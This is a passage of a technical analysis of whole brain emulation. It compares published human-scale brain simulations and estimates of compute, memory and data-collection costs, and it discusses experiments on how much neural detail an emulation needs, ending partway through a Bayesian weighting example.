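The compartmental model used about 1,800 times as much machine capacity per synapse as the spiking model, or about 900 times as much per neuron. Differences in chips, programs and firing rates could easily change these ratios several-fold. Still, they are near the low end of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate that compartments multiply the computation by 1,000 to 10,000, so the "1,000 times more" row in the table of dates roughly shows the effect of moving from a spiking to a compartmental model.

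### Human-scale spiking simulations

Simulations that model each neuron as a single unit have reached the size of the human brain. In 2009 researchers simulated a cat-sized cortex of 1.6 billion neurons on 147,456 processors. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), it ran 643 times slower than real time for each spike per second of average firing rate. Later simulations were much larger.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware |
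|---|---|---|---|
| Igarashi's group, 2022 | 45 billion | 35 trillion | Fugaku |
| Lu and colleagues, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs |
| Feng and colleagues, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 LineShine nodes |

A fourth simulation is in preparation. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports that a team at the Jülich research centre in Germany plans to simulate the human cortex on JUPITER, a European exascale machine, and that a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses has already been demonstrated there. But Golosio and colleagues, several of them from Jülich, say only that JUPITER should be able to hold a network of that size. Their scaling tests used up to 1,024 GPUs on a different machine, with about 230 million neurons. For larger networks, they had a few processes build their own shares of the network, without simulating any activity.

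Whether the 2024 and 2026 runs cover all the brain's synapses depends on how many there are. Feng and colleagues take 100 trillion as the human total. In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary on the 2024 run, Wang and Aimone (2024) use a conservative estimate of a quadrillion, so they count the run's 47.8 trillion synapses as roughly a tenth of the brain's. The run used about a tenth of an exascale machine's speed, and they conclude that a model of every synapse would require roughly today's largest computers.

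Their commentary calls the simulation times impressive but does not give the simulation's speed relative to real time. Feng and colleagues don't give it either. They report a computing time of around 2,900 seconds and a sustained speed of 24.44 petaflops, but not the length of brain activity simulated. If the simulation ran in real time, a human-scale spiking model would need 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about what the roadmap's less demanding rule implies. If it ran 40 times slower, the model would need the roadmap's 10^18 FLOP/s. A 40-fold slowdown would therefore raise the requirement by 1.6 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to about ten years on the commodity trend.

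The sustained speed is also only 1.1% of the peak speed of the nodes in use. Spiking simulations do little arithmetic but fetch and send a lot of data. A message about spikes averages 357 bytes, while the links between nodes work best with packets of several thousand bytes, so sending each message separately would use about 4% of a link's capacity. Feng and colleagues bundle messages going the same way. They also use the natural delay before a spike reaches its target to send it early, while the processors do other work. These methods made the whole program 59% to 262% faster than with standard communication routines.

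Adding nodes speeds up the simulation only up to a point, so a project that wants real time can't simply keep adding them. The whole-brain model needs at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory, and with four times as many it ran almost four times faster. For a model half that size, efficiency fell from 93% on 9,216 nodes to 71% on 18,432, because the nodes finished computing before they finished communicating.

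The LineShine model saves memory in a way that an emulation could not. Its synapses never change, and the program draws their targets, strengths and delays at random, so it can regenerate a synapse from a stored seed whenever a spike arrives instead of keeping it in memory. In a test on part of the model, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. An emulation would have to store its wiring, because a scanned brain's wiring does not come from a random number generator and changes as the brain learns. The roadmap's 8,000 terabytes for level 4 would fit in the roughly 10,600 terabytes on the nodes that Feng and colleagues used, though most of it would sit in the slower of the nodes' two kinds of memory.

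### Size, speed and behaviour

The random synapses also limit what we can learn about brains from the LineShine run. Feng and colleagues used magnetic resonance imaging to divide 86 billion neurons among about 20,000 small volumes of tissue, and diffusion imaging to set how likely neurons in one volume are to connect to those in another. Within each volume, the wiring follows a generic circuit. Random input replaces activity that the model leaves out. In plots of spikes from 5,638 neurons, an epileptic version of the model fires more irregularly than a normal one, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and brain scans.

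The 2024 team fit its model to scans of people at rest and during a visual task. Wang and Aimone consider this important but say it can only "paint the brain in broad strokes". A scan averages over many neurons, so networks with quite different wiring could fit it equally well.

Arkhipov makes the same point about the Fugaku run, which he calls a demonstration of technical feasibility. He told GeekWire that running a brain model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete ...". His model lacks changes in synaptic strength, the effects of neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond) and detailed sensory input. He thinks all three need much more data than anyone has now.

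Learning would also require more computation. Wang and Aimone expect that once models include learning and dendrites (the branches that receive a neuron's input), simulating neurons could eventually take more computation than simulating synapses. Because learning takes seconds to months, they would like simulations to run much faster than real time. At Fugaku's speed, one day of a mouse's life takes 32 days to simulate, so a two-week experiment in which the mouse learns a task would take more than a year.

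## The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 and its timeline model

Figures published with the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues imply that running a human brain model with five electrical compartments per neuron would take about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10^22 for a compartmental model. The gap of almost three orders of magnitude equals 18 years of progress on the commodity trend. It comes from different modelling choices, since how much detail a brain needs is still unknown. Zanichelli and colleagues call hardware requirements "radically uncertain" for that reason. Their project leader, Maximilian Schons, bases his dates for emulation on the cost of collecting data and hardly at all on computing.

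### Two reference scenarios

The report's hardware chapter analyses two scenarios. The simpler one is meant to capture only minimal spiking behaviour, while the more complex one can probably also represent computation in a neuron's branches.

| | Simplified lower bound | Moderately complex |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Leaky integrate-and-fire, one compartment | Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments |
| Synapse | Alpha function | Tsodyks-Markram |
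| Usual time step | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.1 milliseconds |

An alpha-function synapse responds to each spike with a current that rises and fades in a fixed shape. A Tsodyks-Markram synapse also has a store of resources that runs down with use and then recovers, so the synapse's strength varies from moment to moment. Neither kind of synapse changes permanently, so neither model could form new memories. Both scenarios also omit neuromodulators and glial cells, and the estimates cover only the computation needed to run a model, not the possibly large amount needed to fit it to data.

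On its website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) puts the requirements for emulating a human brain at about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, against 5 × 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes for a mouse brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a more detailed breakdown. It takes the computing requirements of each neuron and synapse from the files in *Data Repository* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2026). The author wrote the memo with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and describes the ideas as entirely their own. However, Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the computing estimates, so the arithmetic deserves checking.

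| Part of the model | Number | Operations per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-compartment neurons | 8.6 × 10^10 | 345 | 10^4 | 3.0 × 10^17 |
| Synapses | 1.7 × 10^14 | 8 | 10^4 | 1.36 × 10^19 |
| Total | | | | 1.39 × 10^19 |

The total agrees with the website's rounded figure, and synapses account for 98% of it. The choice of neuron model therefore has little effect on the total. Integrate-and-fire neurons would need at most 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so switching to them would reduce it by about 2%. Consistent with this, Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), an essay for Asimov Press, gives roughly 10^19 FLOP/s for a human brain made of the simplest neurons.

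### Why the figure is 700 times lower than in 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimate used 10,000 compartments per neuron, or 10^15 in all, while the 2025 scenario uses five per neuron, or 4.3 × 10^11. The 2025 scenario also uses 69 operations per compartment per step, compared with 1,000 in the 2008 total. Most of that difference probably comes from the tenfold error in the 2008 total. In the other direction, the 2025 scenario counts synapses separately, whereas the 2008 estimate had roughly one compartment per synapse and added no further operations for them.

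| Change since 2008 | Effect on FLOP/s | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Five compartments per neuron, not 10,000 | 2,300 times lower | −3.4 |
| Correcting the apparent slip in units | 10 times lower | −1.0 |
| Fewer operations per compartment | 1.4 times lower | −0.2 |
| Separate charge for synapses | 47 times higher | +1.7 |
| Net | About 720 times lower | −2.9 |

Most of the gap therefore depends on whether five compartments are enough. Zanichelli and colleagues cite Carlsmith for the view that a handful often suffices, but he was estimating the compute needed to perform the brain's tasks, not to emulate it. They add that highly detailed models could need hundreds of compartments per neuron. Using five hundred would raise the total to about 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which would delay emulation by only three years on the commodity trend because synapses already require so much compute.

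The two scenarios also cover only a small part of the 2008 range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, which Zanichelli and colleagues still quote for a human brain.

### Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives

Fixed time steps waste most of this computation, because a synapse that receives one spike a second is still updated 10,000 times in that second. An event-driven program follows the 2008 roadmap's less demanding rule and updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how far its variables have decayed since the previous spike. For a Tsodyks-Markram synapse, this means computing three exponential decays and the effect of the new spike, which the memo estimates at about 100 operations. At one spike a second, the synapse then needs about 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000.

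Hodgkin-Huxley neurons gain much less, because their voltages change continuously and the program still has to update them at every time step. The neurons still need 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s, while the requirement for the synapses falls to 1.7 × 10^16. The total drops 44-fold, and improving the synapses alone could not reduce it more than 47-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues write that event-driven synapses cut the requirement of their more complex scenario by "several orders of magnitude", which is more than their own figure for compute per neuron allows.

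This change of method also affects how uncertainty about detail turns into uncertainty about dates. The next table applies the memo's costs to different numbers of compartments, assuming one spike per neuron per second. It gives the year in which a million dollars buys the required speed on the 2008 commodity trend.

| Compartments per neuron | FLOP/s, fixed steps | Date | FLOP/s, event-driven synapses | Date |
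|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (integrate-and-fire) | About 10^19 | 2049 | 2 × 10^16 | 2032 |
| 5 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 2050 | 3.2 × 10^17 | 2039 |
| 500 | 4.3 × 10^19 | 2053 | 3.0 × 10^19 | 2052 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 × 10^20 | 2060 | 5.9 × 10^20 | 2060 |

With fixed time steps, uncertainty about whether a brain emulation needs one compartment per neuron or 10,000 creates an 11-year range in its estimated date. With event-driven synapses, the range grows to 28 years, because the simplest models need much less compute and so become feasible earlier, while the compute needed for the most detailed models doesn't change.

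The memo's own estimate starts from a higher total, 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, because it doubles the fixed-step requirement so that synapses can learn. It then divides by 10 to 50 for event-driven simulation, allowing for irregular memory access and messages between chips. A further halving for 16-bit arithmetic gives roughly 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. But 16-bit arithmetic lets a chip do twice as many operations per second without reducing the number the model requires. Without the halving, the range is 6 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and the commodity dates are 2041 to 2045.

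### When memory sets the limit

Event-driven simulation saves arithmetic but very little memory, because the computer must still store every synapse. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes. The memo allows twice that to fit the variables that learning requires, then reduces the total to 3.5 petabytes by using 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model would need about 44,000 chips to fit in memory, several times as many as the arithmetic requires.

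The memo's central estimate is lower, at 20,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to 40,000. This estimate assumes that a project could delete a large share of the weakest synapses. Nobody has tested this in a biophysical simulation of a brain, and it is an odd choice for an emulation, which is supposed to reproduce a particular brain's wiring. Comparable chips sold for about $26,000 each in 2025, so 20,000 would cost about $500 million and 44,000 about $1.1 billion. The hardware cost of a five-compartment human model is thus already close to the top of Sandberg's range of budgets.

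Schons also arrives at 20,000 graphics chips for a human brain, but his calculation is doubtful. Dividing his 10^19 FLOP/s among them gives 5 × 10^14 per chip, which an H100 reaches only on its units for multiplying dense matrices. Brain simulations are too sparse and irregular to use those units. On the chip's general-purpose units, which reach about 1.3 × 10^14 in 16-bit arithmetic, the same work would need about 77,000 chips. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical capacity of the 100,000 H100s in xAI's Colossus cluster at over 10^20 FLOP/s, but for the same reason a brain model could use only about 1.3 × 10^19.

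How fast chips can read their memory is a separate limit. Reading every synapse at every fixed step would take 27 million terabytes a second, the combined memory bandwidth of nine million H100s. Event-driven simulation cuts that to about 11,000 terabytes a second, and the memo treats the problem as solved. But it also says scattered reads achieve only 10% to 30% of a chip's rated bandwidth. At 10%, the simulation would need 36,000 chips, nearly as many as the 44,000 needed to store the synapses. If neurons also fired three times a second, it would need 110,000.

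The claim that such an emulation could run up to five times faster than life is also fragile. With 20,000 chips, updating the neurons would take 11 microseconds of each 100-microsecond step if every chip ran at its peak speed. The largest simulations on Fugaku and LineShine achieved 2% or less of peak speed. At 2%, the same update would take about 570 microseconds, and the emulation would run almost six times slower than life.

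Memory also improves more slowly than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak computing speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Those rates imply tenfold growth in about 4, 10 and 14 years. They are rates for hardware performance, not performance per dollar, so they can't directly replace the decade time in the hardware-date formula. But if moving data is the constraint, a forecast based on FLOP/s per dollar probably underestimates how many years each extra order of magnitude takes.

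### Data as the main obstacle

Hardware has been powerful enough to emulate the smallest brains for decades, but no such emulations exist yet. According to Schons, a 1980s computer chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Modellers lack the data to set each neuron's parameters. No experiment has recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once, partly because its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls.

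Whole-brain recording is further off for larger brains. The best optical methods record a million cells about 20 times a second, which is 2 × 10^7 measurements a second. Schons estimates that sampling every neuron 200 times a second would take 1.4 × 10^10 measurements a second for a mouse and 1.7 × 10^13 for a human. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, or tenfold every eight or nine years. If that continued, researchers could record a whole mouse brain around 2050 and a whole human brain in the 2070s. These dates are probably optimistic, because light penetrates only a millimetre or so into brain tissue. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), writes that whole-brain recording in mice may not arrive until late this century, if at all.

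Anyone who forecasts an earlier date for a mouse emulation therefore assumes that modellers can do without complete recordings. The modellers would have to infer how neurons behave from the cells' shape, connections and proteins, which researchers can measure in dead tissue. Schons regards this approach as promising but speculative.

Mapping the brain's wiring has become much cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a map of the mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging, plus $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct errors in the automatic tracing of neurons. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER has since reduced the human correction needed by a factor of about 80, which would cut the cost of correction to between $90 million and $260 million. Expansion microscopy, which swells tissue in a polymer gel so that ordinary light microscopes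 can resolve synapses, also lets researchers label proteins at the same time. Schons now thinks a project could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

### The Guesstimator and Schons's dates

The project also published an interactive budget model called the Brain Emulation Guesstimator. The user picks an organism and an imaging method, and the program returns a cost breakdown. Zanichelli and colleagues document every formula with its units and inputs, and they invite readers to change parameters by editing a plain data file. Schons describes the Guesstimator as a cost calculator and mentions neither ranges for the inputs nor a probability distribution over dates. Unlike the 2008 table, the model does not convert a level of detail into a year, because computing is only one of many expenses in its budget.

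Schons gives his dates in the essay, and each one comes with a budget.

| Organism | Neurons | Budget | Date | Possible overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | 100,000 to 140,000 | About $100 million | 2029 to 2034 | Not given |
| Mouse | 70 million | About $1 billion | 2030s | 10 times the cost, 10 more years |
| Human | 86 billion | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | 10 times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

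Schons gives these as single estimates with error bars described in words, attaches no probabilities to them, and calls the mouse and human figures optimistic. The error bars run only towards later dates, so the human estimate stretches from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. If the late 2040s are the early end of that range, they are not comparable with Sandberg's median of 2064. In Sandberg's model, emulation arrived by 2050 in less than a quarter of the successful runs.

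The mouse date is also conditional on success with a smaller brain, and the forecast gives no probability that this first stage fails. All of the dates assume that the projects are funded. Schons estimates that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience over the past ten years, and the human project alone would cost several times that. He also extrapolates that a first map of the human brain would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, more than his budget for the entire emulation. The late-2040s date therefore depends on equipment becoming several times cheaper as well as on funding.

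A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. A mouse emulation in the 2030s would have to follow within a few years.

Schons's dates and the FLOP/s figures are also based on different definitions of emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as a minimal emulation if it covers nearly all the neurons, follows an accurate wiring diagram, distinguishes cell types and uses at least single-unit neurons that work at the timescale of spikes. In the essay, Schons also requires lasting changes in the wiring, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, all of which the two hardware scenarios leave out. But he doesn't expect the first emulations to copy anyone in particular. Researchers would combine data from many brains, so the human model of the late 2040s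 would be generic, and his date is too early for a stricter definition that requires an individual's memories.

### If advanced AI comes first

Schons expects AI to speed up parts of the work but doubts that the gains multiply across dozens of sequential steps. Chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue can be cut, stained and imaged. The memo agrees about the physical steps but gives a very different date. It predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, well before the late 2040s. It argues that emulation could follow in about a year or somewhat more.

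According to the memo, superintelligent AI would make the intellectual work, including tracing neurons and designing experiments, nearly free. Three physical stages would remain, each dependent on the one before: establishing how neurons respond and change over time, testing the whole method on a mouse, and scanning a human brain. The memo estimates that these would take six months in total if everything works first time and the project spends about $10 billion on equipment, but considers more than a year likelier. The estimate starts at AGI but relies on superintelligence to remove the obstacles, so any delay between the two would add to the total.

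The numbers are clearest for the scan. Technicians would cut the brain into 1.2 million one-cubic-millimetre blocks and spend four or five days processing each one, with thousands of blocks in progress at once. With the best current method of this kind, imaging the whole brain would take 900,000 microscope-years. The memo reduces this to 16,000 by assuming that someone adapts a microscope that is 56 times faster but currently has too low a resolution to trace dense wiring. Finishing in a year would then take 16,000 microscopes, costing $1 billion to $2 billion in components, and finishing in three months would take four times as many.

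This estimate depends on the level of detail, as the computing estimates do. One pass of the microscope can distinguish four to six proteins, but Schons worries that an accurate neuron model might need hundreds of molecular labels. A hundred labels at five per pass would take 20 passes and about 320,000 microscope-years, so a one-year scan would take 20 years with the same equipment.

If emulation needs fine neural detail, AI would not remove the computing requirement either. The memo uses a forecast that world computing capacity will be equivalent to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027, or about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. Ignoring memory limits, that could run hundreds of five-compartment human brains even with fixed time steps. But it falls short of the 2008 requirement for a single electrophysiological emulation, and a model of the metabolome, at 10^25 FLOP/s, would need about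 1,500 times the forecast capacity. The arrival of AGI could therefore largely determine the date of emulation if five compartments are enough, but hardware would still delay a metabolome-level emulation unless the AI found a much more efficient way to simulate the chemistry.

The memo estimates that emulation could arrive within one year of AGI if someone made it a priority, but it also argues that few people would. Running one emulation on 20,000 rented chips would cost about $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a senior professional, and the AI systems that made it possible would do most of the same work for far less. Adding that year to the memo's 5 to 10 years to AGI gives a date between 2032 and 2037, but only if a government or company is willing to spend billions of dollars on a product with so little commercial use.

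## How experiments on neural detail change the weights

Forecasters have mostly relied on expert opinion, such as the 2007 workshop poll, to judge how much detail a brain emulation needs, but experiments can replace some of it. A result should raise the weight on a tier if that result is more likely when the tier suffices than when it doesn't. The more these two likelihoods differ, the more the weight should change.

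In the most direct experiment, researchers model one circuit at two levels of detail, with the same wiring and inputs, and compare both versions with recordings from living animals. If the coarse version matches as well as the fine one, that circuit probably doesn't need the extra detail. Researchers can also use a coarse model alone to predict what will happen when they switch certain neurons on or off, and then try it in the animal. This is a harder test than matching recordings, because a model can match those for the wrong reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings alone often cannot determine a model's parameters, so they want tests of emulations to include interventions and behaviour in a simulated or robotic body.

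### A spiking model of the fly brain

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled 127,400 neurons of the adult fruit fly's brain. They took the wiring, about 50 million synaptic connections, from electron microscope images, and used software predictions of each neuron's transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. Every neuron is an identical leaky integrate-and-fire unit. The electrical constants come from earlier research, except for one free parameter, which sets how much a single synapse changes the receiving cell's voltage.

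A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 runs, so the response depends on the fly's actual wiring.

They then tested 106 types of cell in the feeding region, using flies in which light activates one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make MN9 fire, and 10 of them made the flies extend the proboscis. Of the 95 types that it predicted would have no effect, four caused extension. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but predicting no effect every time would have been right about 92. The ten correct predictions out of eleven are stronger evidence, because only about one in eight of the types tested caused extension.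 Across all 164 predictions that the team could test, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% excluding this screen.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that Ir94e taste neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both predictions. In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same cell, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate that cell strongly, and calcium imaging, which shows when neurons are active, confirmed this.

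The errors concerned inhibitory neurons and neuromodulation. Every neuron in the model stays silent until something drives it, so the model cannot show what happens when one inhibitory neuron silences another that is already active. The model also failed to predict that flies need a cell type called Usnea for feeding. When the researchers suppressed a gene in Usnea that helps to make neuropeptides (small signalling proteins), the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced, so it probably relies on a chemical signal that the model leaves out. Background firing would be easy to add to a spiking model, and neuropeptides would need another kind of signal, but neither change requires dividing neurons into compartments.

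The study is good evidence that spiking models can predict which neurons drive a short reflex. It is weaker evidence of how precisely they reproduce brain activity, because most tests had a yes-or-no outcome and Shiu and colleagues consider the model's absolute firing rates unlikely to be accurate. They also did not build a compartmental version, so it is unclear whether more detailed neuron models would have corrected any of the errors.

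### One cortical circuit at two levels

Arkhipov, Gouwens and colleagues did build both versions. *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* (2018) describes their model of part of layer 4 of the mouse's primary visual cortex, which receives signals from the eyes through the thalamus. The model has 45,000 neurons, and the central 10,000 have roughly 100 to 200 compartments each. The researchers adjusted the connection strengths using only two half-second trials, one with a grey screen and one with a moving grating, then tested the model on other gratings, photographs, film clips and flashes.

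Next they replaced every compartmental neuron with an integrate-and-fire unit, kept the wiring and inputs, and adjusted the synaptic strengths in the same way. They made two versions, one in which synapses act instantly and another in which the current from a synapse fades over time.

| Measure | Recordings | Compartmental | Spiking, instant synapses | Spiking, fading synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
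| Share of excitatory input that comes from the thalamus | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Gamma rhythm across the population | Present | About 20 Hz | Largely absent | 10 to 20 Hz |
| Responses sparser for films than for gratings | Yes | Yes | Yes, but too sparse overall | Yes, but too sparse overall |

The first row shows the clearest difference. Neurons in layer 4 amplify the signal from the thalamus by exciting one another, so the thalamus supplies only about a third of their excitatory input. In the spiking versions, it supplies more than half. Average firing rates were still about right, but the researchers had adjusted both kinds of model to produce those rates. The spiking models produced similar output from a different balance of inputs, which may be acceptable in a simulation but is a defect in an emulation.

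The rhythm depended more on the synapses than on the compartments, since fading currents partly restored it. But those currents also made the amplification less accurate, so making one component more realistic does not always make the whole model more realistic.

Arkhipov and colleagues do not claim that spiking models cannot match the recordings, because a more thorough method of adjusting the connection strengths might have closed the gap. The compartmental model was also fairly simple, with active ion channels only at the cell body. It failed to reproduce the neurons' preference for one direction of movement, probably because the thalamic input was too simple. In all versions, the wiring rule had a larger effect than the neuron model. Neurons kept their preference for edges at a particular angle only if the strongest connections were between neurons with similar preferences.

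The result therefore only slightly favours compartments. The Allen Institute has since built a larger pair of models of the same visual area. According to *About the model*, each neuron in one version has a counterpart in the other with the same position, inputs and outputs. Another Allen Institute project, *From point neurons to biophysically detailed networks* (2025), fitted integrate-and-fire models to recordings from thousands of cells and proposes a way to convert spiking networks into compartmental ones. Researchers could use such a method to repeat the comparison for many more cell types.

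Detailed models have also passed intervention tests. *Multiscale model of primary motor cortex circuits* describes a simulation of more than 10,000 mouse neurons and 30 million synapses, with input from cells that release the neuromodulator noradrenaline. The simulation accurately predicts how firing changes when experimenters block noradrenaline receptors or inactivate the thalamus. This result shows that a compartmental model can reproduce some effects of neuromodulation, but it should hardly change the weights unless a spiking version of the same circuit fails the same test.

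### How complicated one neuron is

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) asked how large an artificial neural network must be to reproduce one neuron's output millisecond by millisecond. A network needed only one hidden unit to predict the spikes of an integrate-and-fire neuron with a score of 0.997, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

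They then tried to imitate a detailed compartmental model of a rat pyramidal cell, the main type of excitatory neuron in the cortex. Ordinary fully connected networks failed. A network that also processes patterns over time succeeded, scoring 0.991, but it needed seven layers with 128 channels each. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which pass more current when the voltage around them is raised, so that neighbouring synapses reinforce one another. Once the researchers removed the NMDA currents, one layer of 128 units was enough.

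*Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review, cites experiments in which calcium channels let a dendrite respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. A single unit that only adds its inputs and fires above a threshold cannot do this, because the two inputs always add up to more than either alone.

These findings count against the simplest spiking models, but they don't show that a brain emulation needs compartments. Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound, since a smaller one might exist that their training failed to find. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* adds that the accuracy of Beniaguev's networks is already close to its maximum with four layers. The networks were trained to imitate a simulated neuron that received random input. A living cell may be more complicated, or the signals it normally receives may seldom use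 all of its complexity.

The same experiment shows that a modeller can sometimes summarise the compartments. The network replaced thousands of differential equations and ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation. But a summary can still need a lot of computation. The seven-layer network has 9.2 million parameters. If it uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, it needs about 1.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s, roughly 5,000 times as much as the five-compartment neuron in the 2025 hardware scenario. Giving every human neuron such a network would take 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s, although this is an overestimate because many neurons are much simpler than pyramidal cells.

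### Signalling over seconds and learning over days

These experiments all concern neurons whose connections stay fixed. The 2026 memo on emulation and AGI argues that short-term signalling between neurons may need only simple models, while learning depends on molecular machinery. Synapses strengthen or weaken for a few seconds after recent activity, and more lastingly over minutes to hours. Over days and weeks, neurons also form new synapses and remove old ones. Slower processes have more complicated chemistry, and researchers know less about them. An emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but not for longer.

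The memo's main evidence is that learning is sensitive to small molecular changes, whereas signalling seems robust. Benzodiazepine sedatives impair memory formation, and sleep loss disrupts memory consolidation by interfering with protein synthesis. By contrast, patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The memo infers that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would be coherent but would gradually become less like the original person, much as long-term drug use can change someone's mood and personality.

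Learning also seems to depend on where synapses sit on a neuron. According to *Local processors*, a review of research on dendrites, inputs that arrive within milliseconds and micrometres of one another can strengthen the synapses that receive them. Experiments in living animals have found that, after learning, synapses active during a task are clustered on the same branches. A neuron modelled as a single unit has no branches, so its learning rule would have to represent this clustering in some other way.

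The memo's contrast between signalling and learning is too sharp. General anaesthetics also act on receptors and ion channels, and they change brain activity within seconds. The Usnea experiments in flies suggest that neuropeptides matter even for a reflex. The brain-damage evidence is also hard to apply to emulation, because losing some tissue is different from making every neuron slightly inaccurate.

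Evidence that molecules affect learning also doesn't imply that an emulation has to simulate them. A drug might weaken memory by reducing how much a synapse strengthens each time, and a spiking model could represent this with one number. The memo suggests researchers could work out the learning rules in advance, from laboratory experiments or molecular simulations. It estimates that a million laboratory measurements would cost about $100 million and that 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. The molecular simulations would then be a mostly one-time research expense and would not raise the computing speed each emulation needs. The weight on the molecular tier should therefore cover only the possibility that no compact rule works, which is a failure of scale separation.

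No experiment on learning yet compares with the fly study. Researchers would need to follow individual synapses in an intact brain for hours or days, but the highest-resolution imaging methods destroy the tissue, so they can image it only once. Existing learning rules reproduce the changes seen under particular laboratory stimulation, but nobody knows whether they hold for natural activity. Weights for an emulation that learns must therefore rely more on opinion than weights for one that only responds.

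### Weights for different criteria of success

The weights therefore depend on what the forecaster means by a successful emulation.

| Criterion | What the emulation must reproduce | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term behaviour | Responses over seconds or minutes, with fixed connections | Most favourable to spiking models |
| Learning | The same responses, plus changes over hours to weeks | Moves weight to compartmental or molecular models unless a compact learning rule works |
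| A particular person's memories | That person's connections and whatever else stores the memories | Depends on where the brain stores memories |

An emulation that learns as the original does must also respond as the original does, so emulating learning takes at least as much neural detail as emulating short-term behaviour. A forecaster therefore cannot consistently give more weight to spiking models being good enough for learning than to their being good enough for short-term behaviour.

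An emulation could recall a childhood holiday without being able to form new memories, so preserving someone's existing memories is a separate requirement. If the brain stores memories in its wiring and the strengths of its synapses, a spiking model could hold them, provided that the scan measured those strengths accurately. The main difficulty would then be scanning. If some of the information is in the chemical state of each synapse or cell, the model may also have to include that state. Zanichelli and colleagues leave the preservation of personality out of their report and discuss learning only briefly, so their two hardware scenarios are most relevant to short-term behaviour.

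### One update worked through

Suppose a forecaster is interested in short-term behaviour and starts with weights of 30% on spiking models, 40% on compartmental models and 30% on molecular models. The weights add up to 100% because the forecaster assumes that one of the three levels suffices. An experiment then produces a result that is three times as likely if spiking models suffice as under either alternative.

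Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the relative likelihood of the result and rescales the products to add up to 100%. The products are 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for spiking, 0.4 for compartmental and 0.3 for molecular. Dividing by their sum, 1.6, gives new weights of 56%, 25% and 19%. The ratio of compartmental to molecular is still 4 to 3, because the result was equally likely under both.

The forecaster has to estimate this factor, and three is probably too high for the fly study. Even if a full emulation needs compartments, a spiking model with the right wiring might predict which neurons trigger a reflex. If the chance of a correct prediction is 90% when spiking models suffice for a full emulation and 60% when they don't, the factor is 1.5 and the spiking weight rises only to 39%. The forecaster also cannot multiply in a separate factor for each of the 164 predictions, because they all depend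 on the same wiring diagram and simplifications.

A fly result might also be uninformative about humans. If there is a 50% chance that fly and human brains need the same level of detail, and the fly result is otherwise irrelevant to humans, the spiking weight is 43%, halfway between 30% and 56%. Evidence from the mouse cortex lowers it to 34% if the layer 4 result is 1.5 times as likely when spiking models are insufficient as when they are sufficient.

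| Evidence | Spiking | Compartmental | Molecular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 30% | 40% | 30% |
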